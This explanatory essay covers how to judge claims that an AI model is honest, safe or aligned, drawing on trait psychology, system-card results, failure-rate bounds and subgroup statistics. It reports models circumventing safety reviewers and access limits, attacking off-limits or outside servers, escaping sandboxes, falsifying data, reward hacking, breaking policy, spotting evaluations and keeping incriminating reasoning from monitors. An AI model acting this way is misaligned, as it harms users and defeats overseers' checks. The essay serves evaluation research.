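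## Does a verdict on honesty or safety hold in each situation?

Evaluators often sum up a model's behaviour by calling the model honest, safe or *aligned* (acting as its developers and users intend). Such a verdict does not specify how often the model behaves that way, and it can mean at least three different things.

Suppose an evaluator tests a model in 1,000 scenarios that each give it a reason to lie, and it tells the truth in 970. In 50 of the scenarios, a company has told the model to hide a product fault from customers, and the model lies in 25 of those. Whether "the model is honest" is true depends on how we read it.

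| Reading | What it asserts | True of this model? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate | The model told the truth in most of the tested scenarios | Yes, in 97% | The results and the mix of scenarios |
| A disposition that shows everywhere | It nearly always tells the truth in every kind of situation | No, only half the time when told to hide a fault | Enough results from each kind of situation |
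| A bound on the worst case | No situation will lead it to tell a seriously harmful lie | Unknown | A thorough search for the worst situation, or safeguards that limit the harm whatever the model does |

The rate is the easiest of these to establish, but it describes real use only if the test scenarios resemble it. To show that a disposition holds everywhere, an evaluator needs a list of the situations that matter and enough results from each, and bad results in any one of them refute the claim. For the worst case, the evaluator has to look for the situation that brings out the most harmful behaviour, and a search that finds nothing is reassuring only to the extent that it was thorough. A model that often told harmless white lies but never a dangerous one would be safe in the worst case and still have a poor rate of honesty.

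### Traits and situations in people

Psychologists have long disputed whether people have traits in the second sense. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel reviewed studies that compared measures of people's traits with what they did in particular situations, and found that the correlation seldom exceeded about 0.3. One of his examples was a study of honesty from the 1920s, in which Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal in different settings. A child who cheated in one setting was only slightly more likely to cheat in another. Mischel concluded that behaviour varies too much with the situation for broad traits to predict single acts.

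Seymour Epstein replied in *The Stability of Behavior* (1979) that psychologists had been wrong to try to predict behaviour on single occasions. He tracked people's feelings and behaviour over many days. One day predicted another poorly, but the average over about half the days predicted the average over the rest well, with correlations often around 0.8.

Both can be right. Suppose that any two single acts correlate at r across people. An average over k acts then correlates with an average over k other acts at

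kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

and with one further act at

r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

If r is 0.2, this gives:

| Acts in the average | Correlation with another such average | Correlation with one further act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.44 |

The middle column approaches 1 as the number of acts grows, as Epstein argued. The last column can never exceed √r, which is about 0.45 here, so Mischel's point about single acts holds however many acts are averaged. The same arithmetic applies to AI models. Two large sets of honesty tests could rank models in almost the same order, yet the ranking could still be a weak guide to which of two models will lie in a given conversation.

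Mischel and Yuichi Shoda later argued that the way a person's behaviour varies between situations can itself be stable. One child may regularly become aggressive when other children tease him but not when an adult tells him off, while another child does the reverse. Models may have similar patterns. If so, a list of the situations where a model misbehaves would be more useful than a single verdict.

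### Can a model predict where it will misbehave?

The cheapest way to get such a list would be to ask the model. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether this works, using nine evaluations and twelve models from six companies. (Three of the models appear twice, with and without reasoning.)

They divided each evaluation into conditions and measured how often the model showed the behaviour in each one. In the sycophancy evaluation, a condition is one of the 57 subjects in MMLU. The model answers 20 questions on the subject, a user insists that a different answer is right, and the rate is the share of correct answers that the model abandons. In another, the model works as an airline's customer service agent. Customers keep pressing for something the airline's policy forbids, and the rate is the share of eight conversations in which the model makes a forbidden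 change to a booking.

Each model then predicted its own rates, and the researchers correlated these predictions with the measured rates across conditions. When a model had only a description of each situation, the average correlation was 0.04, so its predictions were close to useless. The researchers also tried giving the model more information, and asking it about "capable AI agents in general" instead of about itself.

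| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with measured rates |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself, given its measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| The model, about itself, given the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, given the exact test items | 0.28 |
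| Other models' predictions about themselves, given the exact test items | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Models predicted better with more information, but no better when the question was about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a model's account of itself is mostly a theory of how AI assistants behave. The account is also flattering, since models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general on the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful. A model's statement that it would never deceive a user is therefore very little evidence about what it will do.

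The figure of 0.04 partly reflects models that denied the behaviour in every condition, rather than models guessing at random. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, predicted that it would never give in to pushback on any subject. The researchers score a constant answer as zero because it can't distinguish one condition from another. The measured rates are noisy, since many come from 20 questions or fewer, but the researchers left out cases where noise would have hidden the differences between conditions. The three most advanced models did not do detectably better than the smaller ones, although the data can't rule out a small improvement.

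A low correlation would be unsurprising if all models misbehaved in the same places, because there would be nothing special for a model to know about itself. To check this, the researchers estimated how much of the variation between conditions is specific to each model:

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between a model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is 56%. The share was about 4% for knowledge questions, because models do poorly on the same subjects. It was about 10% for *reward hacking*, which here means choosing an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points, and about 97% for the tests of agents under a policy. These figures are upper limits and depend on which models are compared.

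Results from other models predict only some of a model's behaviours well. They correlated at 0.89 with a model's reward hacking, but at −0.09 with its breaches of airline policy. The model's own predictions of those breaches did no better, with a correlation of 0.01. The airline test had only seven conditions, so both airline figures are rough. Still, an evaluator who wants to know whether a particular agent will break the rules in a given situation probably has to test that agent in that situation.

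### "Better aligned": GPT-6 Astra

Developers report their safety tests in a document called a *system card*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states near the top that Astra "is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol", its predecessor. The table sets that verdict beside some of the results. (The first three rows are for each model's highest reasoning setting.)

| Situation | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
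|---|---|---|
| Tries to get round a refusal by an automatic safety reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Works around a warning or an access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks an off-limits server during a near-impossible hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Simulated office work: any unintended harmful outcome | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Simulated office work: leaks data | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Simulated office work: makes an unauthorised transaction | 7.4% | 4.3% |
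| Simulated office work: contacts outsiders without authorisation | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Simulated coding work: serious misbehaviour | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Astra did better in every row, so the card supports the comparison in each of these situations. It is much weaker evidence of a general trait such as "respects restrictions", because Astra never tried to get round the safety reviewer but worked around about one in five of the warnings and access errors. OpenAI notes that the stakes in the warnings test were mostly low and that the tests ran without the extra safeguards it uses in its products.

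Small changes in a task's wording can matter as much as the choice of model. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%), for example by slipping malicious code into open-source projects. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%).

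Astra's advantage over Sol also fails to hold for at least one kind of misbehaviour. In the coding simulation, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had each model produce the next step. Another model imitated the responses of the software tools, and a monitor flagged 34 cases of serious misbehaviour for Astra and 73 for Sol. A split this uneven would be very unlikely if the two models were equally prone to serious misbehaviour. But the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys.

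Another claim in the card is true of the total but not of every category. OpenAI gives its agents a policy on when to stop and ask the user for approval, and reports that it further reduced the rate of harmful outcomes in office work. Astra's overall rate fell from 3.4% to 3.0%, but its rate of data leaks rose from 4.3% to 4.5% and its rate of service disruptions from 0.0% to 0.3%. Changes this small may well be due to chance, but they don't support the claim that the policy makes leaks less likely.

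Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that seeing no failures in these tests does not establish that Astra will respect every restriction elsewhere. It also cautions that the coding simulation does not directly measure safety outside the company. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, calls the model the most aligned in the world, but the card's alignment tests can't establish that because they compare Astra only with OpenAI's own models.

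The card doesn't establish how Astra behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of an evaluation in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. Because of this and its short testing period, Apollo considers the low rates of misbehaviour it found weak evidence either way. In the coding simulation, Astra expressed such suspicions in 9.6% of cases. When OpenAI excluded every task on which Astra or Sol had done so, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

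The monitor judged misbehaviour in the coding simulation largely from the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning. Some of the drop in flags could therefore have occurred because the monitor missed a larger share of Astra's misbehaviour.

### "Low" risk: Claude Opus 5.5 and its relatives

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. This conclusion is about the worst case, so the model's ordinary behaviour could get somewhat better or worse without changing it.

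Anthropic describes Opus 5.5's results on its standard safety tests as broadly comparable to those of the previous model, Opus 5, but the results varied by category. In long conversations, Opus 5.5 handled biological weapons better, but surveillance and influence operations worse. It gave slightly fewer harmless replies to single harmful requests, mainly because of questions about illegal drugs. Its results on child safety and mental health were about the same. It scored slightly lower on election integrity, but the difference was within the margin of error.

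When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent, without the additional safeguards in its products, the model helped with legitimate security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison and refused malicious requests least often. A developer who does security work and a company worried about misuse would draw opposite conclusions from those results, and neither could tell from the label "low risk" whether the model errs towards helping or refusing.

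Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues for the verdict. It distinguishes pervasive misalignment from misalignment that depends on context, which is close to the distinction between Epstein's traits and Mischel's situations. Anthropic argues that undetected severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. It argues that the expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low, partly because safeguards limit it. It acknowledges that such misalignment may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.

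It makes sense to treat general deception and deception in particular situations separately. If a model were disposed to deceive people everywhere, almost any varied set of tests would give it many chances to do so. If it deceived people only when it handled, say, a company's merger documents, no number of tests without such documents would reveal the deception. Anthropic's verdict is therefore not a claim that the model behaves well in every situation, and the company's argument wouldn't support one.

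The same word can also cover very different rates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, rates the risk as "low rather than very low". Anthropic changed the rating because recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. It released the successor on 9 November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and again rated the risk as low.

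Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports the results of a test in which Anthropic gave these models more than 1,800 tasks in a *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, and the models could solve most of the tasks only by escaping it.

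| Model | Used files or credentials from outside the sandbox | Anthropic's verdict on misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | Low |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | Low |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | Low |

Two models can differ sevenfold in one kind of misbehaviour and still receive the same verdict, because the verdict is about catastrophe and draws on much other evidence. The test gave Mythos 5.1 an unusually strong reason to escape, so the 21% does not estimate how often it would do so in normal use. Mythos 5.2 did better, but it and Fable 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were in an evaluation. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

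Whether Mythos 5.1 is more honest than its predecessors also depends on the situation. Anthropic reports that it is less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it has finished a task. But it is less honest than recent Claude models when a company instructs it to assert something it knows to be false, at least when it judges that the falsehood would do little harm. On factual questions without reference material, it declines to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones.

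### No failures in 300 runs

Some behaviour is so harmful that even a very low rate matters, and an evaluator may run hundreds of tests without seeing it. Suppose a model fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound with 95% confidence is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

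(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 300 runs, 0.05^(1/300) is 0.990, so the failure rate is below about 1%. If, say, only 15 of the runs involved children, then n = 15 for runs involving children. Since 0.05^(1/15) is 0.819, the upper bound on the failure rate in those runs is about 18%.

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
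| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The bound is approximately 3/n when n is more than about 30. To bring it down to 1% for the slice, the evaluator needs about 300 runs in that slice. A test that has 20 slices of 15 runs each would need about 6,000 runs in total to reach 1% in every slice. Each 18% bound also has its own 5% chance of being wrong, so for 95% confidence that all 20 hold at once, the evaluator has to raise each one to about 33%.

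Blandfort and Pawar tested models in 24 versions of a scenario in which an agent can blackmail someone, leak secrets or let a person die, and ran each version 20 times. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 did none of these things in 480 runs. That puts the average rate over the 24 versions below about 0.6%, but the 20 runs of any one version only put its rate below about 14%.

A few hundred runs can easily miss behaviour that larger tests find. Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data, and Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. An evaluator who stopped at 300 runs would have had about a 60% chance of seeing no falsification. When Apollo's instructions explained the harm that false data would cause, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs, which puts the rate under those instructions below about 0.015%.

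Even a low upper bound on the rate of misbehaviour may not be enough for a popular product. OpenAI's monitor has a category above "serious" for behaviour that forms part of a broader misaligned plan, and it flagged no such case for Astra in the 54,218 coding tasks. The upper bound on the rate is therefore about one in 18,000, which would still allow about 550 cases in ten million similar tasks. This calculation assumes that the monitor would detect every such case and that the tasks are a fair sample of the work people will give the model.

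### Forecasting rare behaviour

A developer can't run ten million tests before each release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues propose a way to extrapolate from fewer tests. They estimate each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model would respond to it with the harmful behaviour, whereas an ordinary test records only whether a failure happened. For a specific harmful reply, they can calculate this chance from the probabilities the model gives to each successive word, even if the model never produces the reply. For broader kinds of behaviour, they estimate it by sampling many replies to the same query.

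A few queries have much higher elicitation probabilities than the rest, and these matter most at scale. Jones and colleagues use *extreme value theory*, a branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. If p is a query's elicitation probability, they calculate a score

s = −log(−log p)

For the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above s should fall along a straight line as s rises. The researchers fit this line to the highest scores in their test and extend it to estimate how bad the worst query would be in a much larger sample.

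Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The most dangerous has a one in 10,000 chance of producing instructions for a weapon, and the tenth most dangerous has a one in a million chance. The number of zeros falls from six to four, or by a third, as queries become ten times rarer. On a straight line it will fall by a third again with every further factor of ten:

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
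|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | About 1 in 15 |

If the developer had run each of the 1,000 queries once, the model would almost certainly have passed, and the zero-failure bound would have been 0.3%, or 3,000 failures per million queries. The fitted line, based on the same queries, gives a far more precise forecast of about 1.3 failures per million, with about a 74% chance of at least one, so the developer should expect a failure even though the test produced none.

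Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts could predict behaviour such as help with dangerous chemistry and power-seeking actions at up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. The forecasts are more precise than the zero-failure bound because they rely on assumptions that the bound doesn't need. The line has to stay straight beyond the observed data, and the estimates of very small probabilities have to be accurate. In the example, a slight error in the line's slope would greatly change the figure for a million queries.

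Both methods assume that real queries come from the same population as the test queries. Attackers break this assumption when they keep rewording a request until it works, and so do users who find purposes the developer never thought of. Even if the population stays the same, a test can miss failures on rare kinds of query. Suppose the model fails half the time on a kind that makes up one query in 50,000. A test of 1,000 queries has only a 2% chance of including one, so the fitted line will usually not reflect the problem. A million queries will include about 20, and the model will fail on about ten of them.

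## How is a summary checked against detailed results?

Suppose a developer says that its model "reliably gives correct drug doses" and reports that the model answered 91% of 420 dose questions correctly. A hospital that has the results for each question can check the claim in six steps.

1. Write down the exact claim. "Reliably" is too vague to test, so the hospital settles on "this version of the model gives the right dose at least 90% of the time for each group of patients".
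2. Recompute the 91% from the item-level results.
3. Choose the slices before looking at how the model did in any of them. Here they are adults, children and pregnant women.
4. Estimate the accuracy in each slice, with a confidence interval.
5. Compare each interval with the claim.
6. Word the conclusion to match.

| Slice | Right | Accuracy | 95% interval | Claim of at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
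| Adults | 285 of 300 | 95.0% | 91.9% to 96.9% | Supported |
| Children | 80 of 100 | 80.0% | 71.1% to 86.7% | Defeated |
| Pregnant women | 17 of 20 | 85.0% | 64.0% to 94.8% | Unresolved |
| All | 382 of 420 | 91.0% | 87.8% to 93.3% | Unresolved |

The hospital can conclude that the model meets the standard for adults and misses it for children, but 20 questions are too few to tell whether it meets the standard for pregnant women. The hospital should not write that the model "performs worse in pregnancy", although 85% is lower than 95%. A claim that two versions are equally good would need a paired test in step 4.

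### Checking the scores of single items

Adding up the item scores catches errors in the total, but the item scores may also be wrong, so an evaluator should also read a sample of the model's replies. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a scoring program that could parse only 44% of a Qwen model's replies on TruthfulQA and marked the other 56% as incorrect, yet the resulting score looked plausible. When the auditors reworded the questions, the model replied in a different style, and the score rose and fell with the share of replies the program could parse.

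Even a scoring program that works as intended may apply a rule that nobody has published. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) finds that when a model rambles, part of its score depends on an unstated choice about how to grade such replies. The paper recommends that developers state the rule, report how often it applies and publish more than one score.

Sometimes the question itself is flawed. According to Stanford AI Lab, as many as 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, contain errors. Its researchers look for odd patterns in many models' answers, such as a question that strong models get wrong and weak models get right, and then have human experts review the suspicious questions. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions this method ranked as most suspicious were flawed.

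### What published figures reveal on their own

Without item-level results, a reader can still use the total to calculate the highest and lowest possible scores on a subset of the items, and can check whether the published figures are possible. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) describes a simple way to check whether a reported average is possible. GRIM stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". The check works because a count of people or correct answers is a whole number, so only certain averages can occur.

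One example is a report that 29.1% of 847 people agreed with a statement. Multiplying 847 by 0.291 gives about 246.5, and the nearest whole numbers are 246 and 247. But 246 of 847 is 29.0% and 247 of 847 is 29.2%, so no whole number of people gives 29.1%.

The same check works on AI benchmarks. A single run on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond can't produce a score of 70.0%, because 138 right answers give 69.7% and 139 give 70.2%. A reported 70.0% could still be correct if the developer averaged five runs, because 693 right answers out of 990 is exactly 70.0%.

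GRIM gets weaker as the sample grows. When a percentage is reported to one decimal place, a random wrong figure has about a 20% chance of being possible on a test of 198 questions and about an 85% chance on a test of 847. On tests of 1,000 questions or more, every figure is possible, so the reader needs a second decimal place to detect an error.

Brown and Heathers looked at 260 psychology articles and could test 71, of which 36 contained at least one impossible figure. They asked for the data behind the 21 worst cases and got enough to check nine, all of which had real errors. The causes were mostly mundane, such as a misreported sample size, missing answers or a spreadsheet formula that covered the wrong cells. In one of the nine, some of the apparent inconsistencies arose because Brown and Heathers had misread the article. An impossible figure is therefore a good reason to ask for the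 data but poor evidence of fraud. A later test, GRIMMER, extends the method to standard deviations.

In *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, Fazekas and Kovács (2023) apply the idea to programs that sort cases into two classes, such as fractured and intact bones. Papers usually report several scores for such a program, all calculated from the same few counts. In an example from their software package, *mlscorecheck* (2023), a test has 100 positive and 1,000 negative cases, and the reported scores are a sensitivity of 0.81, an accuracy of 0.8464 and an F1 score of 0.4894.

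With a sensitivity of 0.81, the program found 81 of the 100 positive cases. An accuracy of 0.8464 means it got 931 of the 1,100 cases right, so 850 of those were negatives. It therefore raised 150 false alarms and missed 19 positives. The F1 score follows from these counts:

F1 = 2 × found / (2 × found + false alarms + missed) = 162 / (162 + 150 + 19) = 0.4894

The three scores are consistent. If the paper had printed an F1 of 0.4994, no set of counts would produce all three. In harder cases, the software searches all the possible counts. It uses no statistical inference, so it can't report a false contradiction by chance. If it finds a contradiction, either a score or the reader's understanding of the experiment is wrong.

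Fazekas and Kovács used this kind of check to confirm a serious flaw in research on predicting premature birth. The standard dataset has 38 positive and 262 negative records. One paper reported a sensitivity of 0.9139, a specificity (the share of negatives classified correctly) of 0.9733 and an accuracy of 0.9447. Accuracy is the average of the other two, weighted by the numbers of positives and negatives, so it would be about 0.966 on the standard dataset. It would be 0.9447 with 244 positives, and the paper mentions using artificial copies to increase the positives to that number.

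That is only a rough check, because the paper averaged its scores over five parts of the data. Fazekas and Kovács tried all 918 ways to distribute the original records over five parts, and none could produce the reported scores. With 244 positives, they found a distribution that could. The test data had apparently included near-copies of the program's training examples. Other researchers had reached the same conclusion about 11 papers by laboriously rebuilding the methods.

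Consistency tests can also show that a ranking compares scores calculated in different ways. Papers on finding blood vessels in photographs of the retina often use the same 20 test images. Around 30% of each image is a black border, which obviously contains no vessels. A program that is 94% accurate on the rest of the image would score 95.8% if its developers also counted the border. Fazekas and Kovács tested the scores in 100 papers and found that some fitted one way of counting and some the other, while about 30% fitted neither. Most papers didn't say which way they had used, and ranked their methods against scores calculated the other way.

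A published gain may also be too small for the test to detect. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) collected 17 claims of improvement on MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 prompts. None was larger than the minimum detectable gain the paper measured for a test of that size.

Figures that pass all these checks can still be false. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) points out that the checks were not designed for papers in which a language model made up whole tables. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a subtler problem in papers by AI research agents, where a number is real but comes from a different run than the one the paper names. A program that only searches the agent's output for the number will miss this error, so the evaluator has to trace each number to the run that produced it.

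### Why small slices mislead

An evaluator who has the item-level results can easily find a slice that looks bad. Take a model that is 90% accurate on every kind of question, and divide 2,000 of its results into 100 slices of 20. The model makes two errors per slice on average, and the chance of exactly k errors is

P(k) = C(20, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions from 20. A slice scores 70% or lower if it has six or more errors. The chances of zero to five errors add up to 0.9887, which leaves 0.0113 for six or more. The chance that all 100 slices avoid this is 0.9887¹⁰⁰, or about 0.32. So there is about a two in three chance that at least one slice scores 70% or lower, although the model has no weak slice. About 12 slices will have perfect scores, which are equally meaningless.

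The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the usual significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 100 slices, the threshold drops from 5% to 0.05%, so a slice counts as weak only if a slice with normal accuracy would have less than a 0.05% chance of doing that badly. In the example, that means eight or more errors, or a score of 60% or lower. The chance of any false alarm across the 100 slices falls to about 4%.

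But the correction makes real weaknesses harder to find. If the model's true accuracy in one slice is 70%, it has only about a 23% chance of making the eight or more errors needed to flag that slice. A search that flags nothing is therefore weak evidence that every slice is fine.

The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict. It tolerates some false alarms, but limits the share of flagged slices that they are expected to make up, for example to 5%. The evaluator sorts the m slices by p-value, from lowest to highest, and finds the largest k for which

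p-value of slice k ≤ 0.05 × k / m

Slices 1 to k then count as weak. Suppose five of the 100 slices have seven errors each, which gives each a p-value of 0.0024. The limit for the fifth slice is 0.05 × 5/100, or 0.0025, so all five count as weak. Bonferroni would flag none of them, because it doesn't account for five such bad slices being much harder to explain by luck than one. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) uses the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to test all 57 MMLU subjects at once.

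With both methods, an evaluator who looks at 100 slices and reports three must correct for all 100. Evaluators should therefore choose the slices in advance, as researchers do with subgroups in clinical trials. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) describes checks of whether a treatment works consistently across perhaps 10 to 30 subgroups named beforehand.

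### Three estimates for a small slice

*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) observes that evaluators often drop very small groups or merge them into a category called "other", so nobody learns how the model performs on them. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways to estimate a model's accuracy on a small slice of data.

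The *direct estimate* is the slice's own average. It is right on average, but with few questions it can be far off. The *regression estimate* ignores the slice's own average and predicts its accuracy from the results on other slices, so it is steadier but will be wrong if the slice is unusual. The *empirical Bayes estimate* is a compromise between the two:

estimate = B × regression estimate + (1 − B) × direct estimate

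B = V / (V + A)

V is the sampling variance of the direct estimate, which is large when the slice has few questions. A measures how far slices' true accuracies tend to be from the regression's predictions. To estimate A, the evaluator averages the squared gap between the direct and regression estimates over all slices, then subtracts the average V, because part of the gap is sampling noise.

Suppose a model gets 12 of 20 questions about children's doses right, or 60%, while the regression predicts 85%. V is 0.6 × 0.4/20, or 0.012. If A is 0.004, B is 0.75, and the estimate is 0.75 × 85% + 0.25 × 60%, or about 79%. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*, because it pulls extreme results towards the prediction. With more questions and the same 60% score, the slice's own results count for more:

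| Questions in the slice | Weight on the regression (B) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% | 78.8% |
| 200 | 23% | 65.8% |
| 2,000 | 3% | 60.7% |

Fogliato and colleagues tested the three estimates on four small open models from 2023 and 2024. They drew small samples from large benchmarks, estimated accuracy on each topic, and compared the estimates with accuracy on the full benchmark. On multiple-choice tests, empirical Bayes had a mean squared error that was on average 30% lower than the direct estimate's and 20% lower than the regression's. Its confidence intervals were about 20% narrower than the direct ones. The empirical Bayes intervals were meant to contain the true value 95% of the time, and in most cases they did so at least 90% of the time.

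On the text-generation tasks in BIG-bench, where most slices were large, the direct estimate had the smallest typical error, at about 3 percentage points, compared with 4 for empirical Bayes and 14 for the regression.

The regression's predictions also varied mainly between models and were much the same for every topic. Shrinking a slice's estimate towards these predictions therefore comes close to assuming that the slice resembles the model's overall average, which is often what an evaluator wants to check.

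This matters most for slices that really are bad. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) works out exactly when shrinkage towards a fixed value reduces the expected squared error for one slice. In the notation used here, it does so only if

(true accuracy − prediction)² < V × (2 − B) / B

With B at 0.75 and V at 0.012, the right-hand side is 0.02, so shrinkage helps only if the true accuracy is within about 14 points of the prediction. If the model's true accuracy on children's doses is 60%, the direct estimate will typically be off by about 11 points, while the shrunken estimate will typically be off by about 19 and will nearly always be too high. Shrinkage makes a whole table of slices more accurate on average, but it makes the estimates less accurate for the few slices that differ most from the rest. A safety report that uses shrinkage should also print each slice's own average.

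Later methods mostly differ in where they borrow information from. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) estimates results for combinations such as women over 64 by adding up an effect of sex, an effect of age and an effect of the combination. It can also use summary figures from other customers of the same model, and was more accurate with data from even one other customer. *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (Li and Ignatiadis, 2025) corrects another model's predictions for bias in each slice, then shrinks the slice's estimate towards those predictions.

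Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, avoid borrowing from other slices when the slices are separate categories. Suppose a slice has 200 questions, and experts have graded the model's answers to a random 20 of them. A language model can cheaply grade all 200. If its average grade is 70% on the 20 and 76% on all 200, the 20 were probably harder than usual, so the experts' figure of 60% is probably too low. The method adjusts it by a multiple b of that difference:

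estimate = 60% + b × (76% − 70%)

If b is 0.8, the estimate is 64.8%. The cheap grades can be badly biased without spoiling the result, because the bias affects both averages. Across eight benchmarks, the method was 2.73 to 11.03 times as efficient, roughly equivalent to having that many times as many expert grades.

An evaluator can also use the data to decide whether to pool results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial with five laboratory tasks, fitted one set of statistical models that treated the tasks separately and another that pooled them. The researchers chose a pooled model because it better predicted results left out of the fitting. Narrow intervals alone are a poor reason to choose a method. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (Yavuz and Kaplan, 2026) tested two ways to estimate school results for small groups, and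 one gave narrow intervals that missed the true value far too often.

### Automatic search for weak slices

A program can examine far more slices than a person would think to name. If every question has ten yes-or-no labels, such as whether it concerns a child or requires a calculation, then combinations of up to three labels define 1,160 slices. The program can calculate the model's accuracy on each and list the worst. Other programs group similar cases without using labels, as in the search for X-rays with no chest drain.

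Such a search almost always underestimates the model's accuracy on the worst slice it finds. In the example of 100 slices with a true accuracy of 90%, the worst will score about 70% on average, because the program picks the slice whose score chance has lowered the most. On new questions of the same kind, the model will be right 90% of the time.

A search result is therefore a hypothesis, and testing it requires data that the search did not use. The evaluator can set aside half the results before searching, or write new questions that fit the description of the slice. Fifty questions will often be enough. A model that is 90% accurate on the slice has only about a 2.5% chance of scoring 80% or lower on 50 fresh questions, while a model that is 70% accurate has a 96% chance. The number of slices the program tried doesn't matter, because the fresh test involves only one. If the evaluator tests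 the worst ten slices on fresh data, they need to correct for only ten comparisons.

The slice also needs a description that a person can apply to new cases. If the program reports only "cluster 14", nobody can write more questions of that kind or warn users about them.

### Searching the transcripts of agents

An AI agent's result on a single item may be a transcript with hundreds of steps, and a score of 0 or 1 leaves out most of what happened. Evaluators now use language models to read these transcripts. Docent, a tool from the research lab Transluce, lets an evaluator search a set of transcripts for a behaviour described in words, such as "the agent edits the tests instead of fixing the bug".

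*RECLAIM* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the findings of machine learning papers, uses Claude Sonnet 5 to audit every run. The auditor treats the agent's final report as a list of unproven claims and traces each number to the step that produced it. If the agent copied a number from the paper instead of measuring it, the run scores zero. Such an auditor can catch misattributed numbers that a simple search would miss. It reads a run's logs and files in minutes, so auditing every run is feasible.

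These readers make mistakes. *RECLAIM* cites an F1 score of 0.83, measured against human graders, for the language model that grades another benchmark, PaperBench. A reader would get that score if, for example, it found 83% of the real cases and was right about 83% of the cases it flagged.

Errors have a larger effect when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain cheating, and the reader finds 90% of them but also flags 2% of the honest ones. It will flag 90 transcripts correctly and 198 wrongly. Someone who takes the flags at face value will report a cheating rate of 2.9% when the true rate is 1%. If people have checked a sample of flagged and unflagged transcripts, the evaluator can correct the figure:

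true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (share of real cases found − false alarm rate)

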